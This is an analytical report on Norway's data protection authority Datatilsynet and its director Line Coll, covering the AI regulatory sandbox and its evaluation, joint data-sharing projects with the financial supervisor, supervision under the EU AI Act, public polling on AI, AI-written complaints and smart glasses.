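Datatilsynet commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. Stenstadvold and colleagues reviewed documents and conducted 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, six with participants, four with the funding ministries and two with the authority's staff and managers. They did not examine whether the sandbox was worth its cost. They also found it hard to measure the sandbox's effect on organisations that had not taken part, although helping them was one of its main aims.

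The number of applications had fallen in every round:

| Application deadline | Applications | From the private sector | From the public sector | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Two participants in the second round shared a project, so Datatilsynet had completed ten projects by April 2023 and had two more under way. Of the 63 applications, 19 concerned health and 11 finance. Datatilsynet attributed the decline in applications to less marketing and, in 2022, to being more specific about what it wanted. The evaluators did not think fewer applications were necessarily a problem if the questions were good, but they warned that it could become harder to include a range of participants, from start-ups to large public bodies.

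The participants were very satisfied. Several valued having someone to challenge their thinking, and one said it would have been very risky to develop a product in a legal grey area without the sandbox. The evaluators doubted that participants could have gained as much elsewhere. But the evaluators interviewed only six participants, all of whom had received free advice, so the praise is less informative than the criticism.

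The sandbox was criticised for having too many lawyers and too little technical expertise. When projects did have strong technical expertise, the participants had usually brought it themselves. Such expertise matters because technology can sometimes solve a problem that legal analysis cannot. With federated learning, for example, banks may not need permission to share their customers' data.

Outside experts also doubted that the lessons reached enough people. The newsletter had grown from 115 to 591 recipients and podcast episodes mostly had 600 to 800 listeners, but several experts thought Datatilsynet was mainly reaching "the congregation", those who already followed its work. It had little contact with universities and struggled to reach large technology companies. Some final reports were too superficial for developers to use, and the reports seldom referred to earlier decisions or European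 guidance. Participants and Datatilsynet's own staff thought the reports took too long to approve.

The new role was also difficult for some employees. Caseworkers who normally carried out inspections had to learn to advise instead, and some lawyers disliked giving advice they were not completely sure of. Some project leaders did not want to lead another project.

The evaluators recommended bringing in more technical expertise and using permanent, experienced project leaders. They asked Datatilsynet to consider choosing priority areas, as the British authority does, and to work more closely with other agencies. They also wanted faster approval, more thorough reports and more publications that drew lessons from several projects. Datatilsynet had published one such publication in January 2023, using three projects to explain how organisations should inform people about AI.

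### Rolling admission and projects with the financial supervisor

In 2025, Datatilsynet developed a way to admit projects to the sandbox continuously instead of in rounds, and changed the scope of its reports to publish findings faster and more simply. It also began using more answers from the sandbox in its general guidance. One full-time coordinator now works on the sandbox and borrows lawyers, technologists and other specialists from the rest of the authority. Datatilsynet said the reorganisation was in line with the evaluation.

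That is only partly convincing. A full-time coordinator provides some continuity, but the evaluators had asked for experienced project leaders. Simpler reports may reach more people, but they may not provide the technical depth that developers lacked.

Datatilsynet completed two projects that year. One examined whether Akershus University Hospital could use a national service for powers of attorney when following up patients at home. The other was about a method that the start-up Mobai and others had developed to reduce the risks of using biometric data to verify people's identity. Mobai had joined the sandbox in spring 2023, so if this was the same project, it lasted far longer than the three to six months in the original framework.

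The evaluators' advice on priorities and cooperation is easier to see in Datatilsynet's work with Finanstilsynet, the Financial Supervisory Authority, which has its own sandbox. Finanstilsynet's *Invitasjon til regulatorisk sandkasse* (2024) invited banks to explore ways of sharing data to fight financial crime. The Norwegian company Finterai had brought a similar problem to Datatilsynet in 2021. A single bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn what sets them apart, so its systems flag many innocent ones. But the transactions contain personal data, which banks cannot freely share.

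Datatilsynet's annual report for 2025 gives two figures for these joint projects. In her statement, Coll wrote that the authorities had admitted four, while the chapters on the sandbox and data sharing count five. Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) confirms that five were admitted. Coll may have left out the project by BN Bank and a tax research centre. The two partners wanted to know whether banks could deal with smaller tax irregularities more precisely than by reporting them to Økokrim, the national authority for economic crime, but they had to clear up basic questions with Økokrim and the tax authorities before a sandbox trial could start.

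The other projects concerned fraud, money laundering and a channel for the public to report insurance fraud. DNB, Norway's largest bank, worked with other banks and the Norwegian Computing Center on sharing data between payment providers. According to Norsk Regnesentral's *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet* (2026), the group recommended starting with manual sharing as soon as possible, but a central hub needed further legal clarification. Stø, the company behind the electronic ID system BankID, called for clearer rules on exchanging information to prevent fraud. As with NAV, the sandbox could identify unclear laws, but changing them was up to lawmakers.

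### Child welfare and the EU AI Act sandbox

In October 2026 Datatilsynet concluded that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare, as Blom reported in *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (2026), an article in the local government newspaper *Kommunal Rapport*. Erlend Methi, the authority's legal director, hoped the project's report would be useful to other municipalities considering AI. Sandbox reports have the same purpose, but whether this was a sandbox project is unconfirmed. The headline called the conclusion a "green light", but if the sandbox's usual terms applied, the report is guidance, not an approval, and the municipalities remain responsible for how they use the technology.

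Norway is preparing a separate sandbox under the EU AI Act. In 2025 the ministry asked Datatilsynet to set it up with Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, and Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. It will be part of KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), a national initiative for responsible AI. When Coll signed the annual report in March 2026, the three agencies had a plan and a cooperation agreement but were still setting the sandbox up.

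In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a presentation for Digdir, Schultz explained how the AI Act sandbox will differ from Datatilsynet's own. It is for providers of AI systems that are not yet on the market. Participants can get some relief from fines and use their work in the sandbox when they seek certification. They may also use personal data to develop and test certain systems, including those that improve public services or their efficiency. NAV's sick-leave model, which had lacked a clear legal basis for development, might have fitted that description.

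## Line Coll on generative AI and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four months after Coll became director. Two days later she gave a talk on the Privacy Commission's proposals without mentioning AI in her slides. Coll wanted privacy to be discussed beyond expert circles. She backed all the commission's recommendations on schools and kindergartens. She also supported a ban on advertising based on people's online behaviour if it targets minors or relies on sensitive data. She had hoped for a braver assessment of the total amount of surveillance in society.

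Coll was given the topic of the talk, so the fact that she left out AI means little on its own. But her first signed statement, from 15 March 2023, covers the authority's work in 2022 and does not mention AI either. Coll called the sandbox a success and thought it worth the roughly five full-time equivalents it used, but did not say what its projects were about. She gave more space to the war in Ukraine, the Privacy Commission and the growing caseload.

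### AI in the signed statements

A year later Coll wrote that AI had become common property in 2023. She discussed it in the last part of her statement in Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2023*, after a legal battle with Meta and a long account of reorganisation. She argued that AI systems need data, much of it personal, so people must be able to trust those who use it. Organisations earn that trust, she wrote, by following the GDPR, which she called a "framework for trust". She admitted that following the rules would not always give quick solutions.

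Coll put the argument even more briefly on 20 March 2024, at a breakfast seminar on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). In her slides, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Ansvarlig bruk av generativ KI* (2024), she put question marks after "lawful = ethical" and "ethical = safe", but none after "lawful = trust". That last equation is doubtful because people can rarely see whether an organisation follows the law, so they may distrust a lawful system or trust an unlawful one.

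AI moved up to the second sentence of Coll's statement in Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2024*. She wrote that nearly all incoming cases touched on technological challenges and AI "in one way or another", and repeated this almost word for word the next year. The phrase is too broad to show how many cases were about AI. A clearer sign of AI's importance is that "data sharing and AI" became one of the authority's three priority areas in 2025, alongside children and the sandbox. It had not been a separate priority in 2023 or 2024.

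### What Coll told organisations to do

In its 2024 slides *Personvern og generativ KI*, Datatilsynet described privacy problems at three stages of generative AI. First, developers train a general model, often on data scraped from the internet. When someone adapts the model to a particular purpose, it may reveal personal data. Finally, people who use the model can generate new information about others or guess private details, and its output is hard to correct or delete. Datatilsynet suggested training on lawful datasets, removing identifying details and storing data locally.

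When a Norwegian user asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children. The story included real details, such as the city where he was born. On 20 March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Datatilsynet about OpenAI over this response, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*. A company can correct a customer register by changing one entry, but a language model has no such entry for each person, so false information is harder to correct.

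At the 2024 seminar, Coll recommended that organisations make internal rules on what employees may type into AI tools, and distinguish between private and work accounts. She also advised them to plan how to detect errors and bias, and to assess the risks to people's privacy before they start. She told them to read the contract to find out whether the supplier trains its model on their data, and whether they can opt out.

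Under the heading "Follow the rules!", Coll listed the GDPR, the EU AI Act and several Norwegian laws, including the Penal Code. She did not ask for new legislation. Jens Andresen Osberg of Digdir went further at the same seminar, arguing that applying the existing rules was more than enough work. He also pointed out that these rules are often vague, for example about what it means to use AI fairly.

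One of the sandbox projects Coll highlighted involved NTNU, the university in Trondheim, which wanted to introduce Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The project found that Copilot would expose and greatly amplify existing weaknesses in the university's access controls. An assistant that searches everything an employee can open may find in seconds a badly protected file that might otherwise go unnoticed for years. In Datatilsynet's *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget* (2025), a submission to a committee on AI in higher education, senior adviser Magnus Mühlbradt therefore wrote that institutions must put their data in order before introducing such tools. He also suggested national guidelines so that each university would not have to make the same assessments alone.

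Employees sometimes use AI tools without waiting for such assessments. In 2025 Datatilsynet received many reports of people who had used unapproved AI tools to record and transcribe online meetings without the other participants' consent.

### What Norwegians thought in January 2024

The polling company YouGov asked 1,009 adults about AI in January 2024 for Datatilsynet and the Norwegian Board of Technology. The figures below are percentages. Datatilsynet combined those who fully or partly agreed into one group, and those who fully or partly disagreed into another.

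| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am worried about how AI uses my personal data | 59 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| It is frightening that AI can increasingly seem and communicate like a human | 57 | 22 | 13 | 8 |
| It is positive to be able to discuss everyday tasks with AI | 33 | 24 | 27 | 16 |
| The rise of AI is, on the whole, good news for Norway | 29 | 29 | 26 | 17 |
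| It is a good development that lonely people can have AI to talk to | 28 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| A digital AI assistant at work could make me more efficient and creative | 28 | 20 | 31 | 21 |
| It is positive if pupils can have personalised AI assistants at school | 27 | 23 | 31 | 19 |
| I would see an AI psychologist if I needed to and the health authorities had approved it | 16 | 14 | 54 | 16 |

At most a third of respondents agreed with any one positive statement, but opinion on most of the statements was fairly evenly divided. The exception was the AI psychologist, which a majority rejected even with approval from health authorities. This is a problem for Coll's argument that lawful use creates trust, although such approval is not the same as compliance with the GDPR, and people may have had other reasons to prefer a human. The survey is also nearly three years old, and many more people have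 used such tools since.

### The AI strategy of March 2024

Datatilsynet's overall goal in Datatilsynet's *Strategi for arbeidet med kunstig intelligens* (2024) was to contribute to the responsible development and use of AI. It had four aims for its work with the outside world:

- Use its existing powers. It would give practical guidance, be a clear voice for privacy in the debate, and give priority to inspections and cases that affect many people or can set a precedent.
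- Learn from the sandbox. It would choose AI projects on problems that Norwegian organisations need help with, and pass on the lessons.
- Cooperate with researchers, industries and other authorities, partly to avoid doing the same work twice.
- Follow new legislation on AI. It would comment on proposals, explain how new laws fit with the GDPR, and keep considering which role it should have itself.

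Another five aims concerned the authority's own organisation. All employees were to have basic knowledge of AI, and each section would handle the AI cases in its own field, with help from an interdisciplinary group. Datatilsynet would also use AI tools itself, because it thought a small organisation had much to gain from automation and its staff would understand the technology better if they used it. Staff would get internal guidelines, including on what information they could share with these tools. Datatilsynet also aimed to develop better methods for inspecting AI. It already had criteria for this, and would bring in outside experts when it lacked the expertise itself.

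The strategy contains no budget or measurable targets, and its only fixed deadline is a yearly revision. Datatilsynet seems to have made more progress on guidance than on inspection. In 2025 it gave talks on AI at work, made a video about Copilot and met employers' and employees' organisations to learn how employers use AI, but none of its inspections that year was mainly about AI.

### Watchdog and guide dog

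Andersen and colleagues also focused on the balance between guidance and enforcement when they evaluated Datatilsynet for DFØ, the state's agency for public management, in August 2024. They concluded that it should be both a watchdog and a guide dog. Sometimes it must tell an organisation to stop, but then it should also help the organisation find another way forward.

Some interviewees wanted more concrete advice from Datatilsynet, and more help when privacy stands in the way of sharing data to solve a serious social problem, such as economic crime. Datatilsynet answered that it weighs such concerns all the time, but lacks capacity and often needs to be invited earlier. Its task is to protect privacy, and if privacy conflicts with other important interests, it wants politicians to decide which should come first.

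Advising an organisation can make it awkward to inspect the same organisation later. Andersen and colleagues recommended that employees word their advice so that it does not bind the authority in a later inspection. They did not want to separate advisers from inspectors, because a small agency would then make poor use of its expertise. Non-binding advice leaves Datatilsynet free to act, but it may not be much help to a company that wants to know whether its AI system is legal.

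The evaluators thought Datatilsynet achieved a lot with few resources and needed more, but they did not say how much more. They also thought money alone would not reduce the long handling times. They considered better management the most important improvement, since leaders had little tradition of setting clear priorities or telling employees how much time a case should take.

Coll had started on some of this before the evaluation. In 2023 Datatilsynet invited more than 160 organisations to discuss how it could give more practical help, or move from the "safe trunk" out onto the "operational twig". It also developed a new management system that year. In her signed statement in the annual report in March 2025, Coll mentioned both the need for more resources and the recommendations to become more efficient. Elsewhere in the report, Datatilsynet wrote that more cases, greater complexity and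 wider responsibilities made it impossible to do the job fully responsibly through efficiency alone.

By the end of 2025 Datatilsynet had started every measure in its plan for following up the evaluation, and finished most of them. It now sorts complaints by difficulty and uses more standard texts. It also sent nearly twice as many letters that simply remind an organisation of its duties, up from 238 in 2024 to 463 in 2025. Decisions to impose sanctions or other corrective measures fell from 44 to 36, which the authority attributed to pressure on its resources. It wants to issue more fines in future. The move towards guidance therefore partly reflects limited resources, since a letter takes much less work than a sanction.

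### Meta and LinkedIn train on users' content

In 2025 Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn began training their AI assistants on what their users had posted. Many people contacted Datatilsynet about it, and two of the three most-read news items on its website that year were about Meta's plans. Datatilsynet explained what the training involved and how users could opt out, as it had done when concern grew in 2024. It also sent comments to the platforms through the Irish data protection authority.

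The reason is that, under the GDPR, when a company operates in several EEA countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned can object to the draft. The Irish authority leads for these platforms. Datatilsynet was a concerned authority in 381 new cases in 2025, and led 50.

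The GDPR makes an exception for urgent cases, in which a concerned authority can impose temporary measures in its own country. Datatilsynet used this exception against Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023. Meta took the authority to court, and Coll later called the outcome an important victory for privacy in Norway and the rest of Europe. But the litigation was on a scale the authority had never experienced, which is a reason not to use the exception often. Datatilsynet mentions no temporary measures in its account of the AI training in 2025.

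In practice, users mainly got advice on how to opt out. This helps people who hear about the training in time and can find the right setting, but it does less for people who appear in someone else's pictures or posts.

### Who will supervise the EU AI Act

The GDPR applies when an AI system uses personal data. The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves and sets stricter requirements for those that pose greater risks. Much of the supervision resembles the control of other products on the market, so Norway had to decide which authorities would be responsible for it.

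The government announced its plan in March 2025. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), a supplement to the allocation letter dated 27 June, sets out the division of labour. Nkom is to coordinate the authorities that supervise the market, be Norway's contact point with the EU and give guidance on the Act. Digdir will host KI-Norge, including the new sandbox. Datatilsynet keeps its responsibility for the GDPR and will monitor the use of personal data in sandbox projects.

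Their responsibilities will often apply to the same system. If an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, one authority may have to check whether the system meets the requirements of the AI Act, while Datatilsynet checks whether the employer may use the applicants' data. The ministry asked the three agencies to agree by 14 November 2025 on who should give guidance on what. In its AI strategy, Datatilsynet had warned against unnecessary fragmentation, and it still thinks shared supervision will work only if the authorities have clear roles and enough resources.

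In its response to the consultation on the bill, Datatilsynet asked to be designated as a market surveillance authority, according to Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. The government had already chosen Nkom as coordinator, so Datatilsynet would have supervised only part of the field. The request has some support in the Act, which assigns supervision of certain uses of AI by the police, border authorities and courts to data protection authorities or equally independent bodies.

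It also asked for a national ban on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their participation, usually from a distance, for example with a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The AI Act restricts the police's use of such systems in real time, but it allows exceptions, and countries may adopt stricter rules.

The ministry aimed to present the bill to the Storting in spring 2026, but whether it did so is unconfirmed. The rules do not seem to have been in force in July 2026, because Coll was still criticising their absence that month.

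### Complaints written with AI

Datatilsynet received four complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024, and 54 in May 2025. Complaints of all kinds from private individuals roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. By December 2025, nearly half of the complaints were wholly or partly AI-generated, according to Mehammer's *Datatilsynet vasser i ordrike KI-klager* (2026).

AI makes it easier for people to find out that they can complain and to write the complaint, which may help those who would otherwise have given up. But Datatilsynet says these complaints typically cite a wide range of legal provisions, some of which are barely relevant or don't exist. They are also so general that caseworkers struggle to find out what happened and whether the person has contacted the organisation. Coll quoted a colleague who said handling them felt like helping a machine, not a human.

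How much of the increase AI caused is unclear. Datatilsynet received an average of 154 complaints a month in 2025, up from 75 the year before, and the growth in AI-written complaints is large enough to account for much of that increase. But some people who used AI would have complained anyway. Datatilsynet had also introduced a digital complaint form in April 2024, and complaints rose immediately afterwards. The Swedish and Danish authorities have also seen strong growth, which the Norwegian form cannot explain.

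Datatilsynet writes in its 2025 report that AI-written complaints lead to longer handling times, but also that its general handling time has fallen. Both can be true if these complaints take longer than others and the new routines have saved more time elsewhere. The greater risk may be to work that doesn't start with a complaint. Datatilsynet fears that if the trend continues, complaints will occupy all its lawyers and technologists, leaving less time for inspections and guidance. It writes that, in the worst case, it could itself fail to meet the GDPR's requirements.

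Coll's answer was to offer better guidance and to use AI responsibly in the authority's own work, as long as it brought measurable gains. AI could help caseworkers sort and summarise long complaints, but it cannot supply facts that the complainant has left out.

### AI glasses

Coll took a harder line in the summer of 2026, when shops were already selling glasses with cameras and AI. In July she called for a quick study and a possible halt to sales, objecting that the glasses had gone on sale before rules on facial recognition and other matters were in place.

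The usual answer on smart glasses was that existing law covers them too, and that a new act on digital services would give technology companies more responsibility in 2027. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Coll called saying that today's rules apply "a bit passive and reactive". She agreed that they do, but said society can also ban things if the rules are inadequate, and thought Norway had not had that discussion.

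Despite the digitalisation minister's refusal to look into a ban, Coll repeated in August that smart glasses need specific regulation in addition to the European rules on privacy and AI, because lawmakers wrote those rules with other challenges in mind. Her position contradicted an opinion that three ministers had recently published, according to MLex's *Smart glasses need specific regulation, Norwegian privacy regulator says* (2026). She also said that the companies behind the glasses collect too much personal data.

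This differs from her message in 2024, when she told organisations to follow existing rules. The two positions are compatible because the glasses raise a problem that an employer's use of Copilot does not. The GDPR does not cover what people do for purely private purposes, and many wearers are private individuals. The people they film may not notice, and have no contract or privacy settings to rely on.

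The weak point in Coll's proposal was its legal basis under EEA law, which Datatilsynet had not examined. The EEA agreement generally requires Norway to admit goods lawfully on sale in other member countries, unless Norway can justify a restriction, for example on grounds of public security or health. A ban would have to be suitable and go no further than necessary, so the government would probably need to explain why milder measures, such as a ban on facial recognition in the glasses, were not enough. The quick study Coll asked for could have examined that question.
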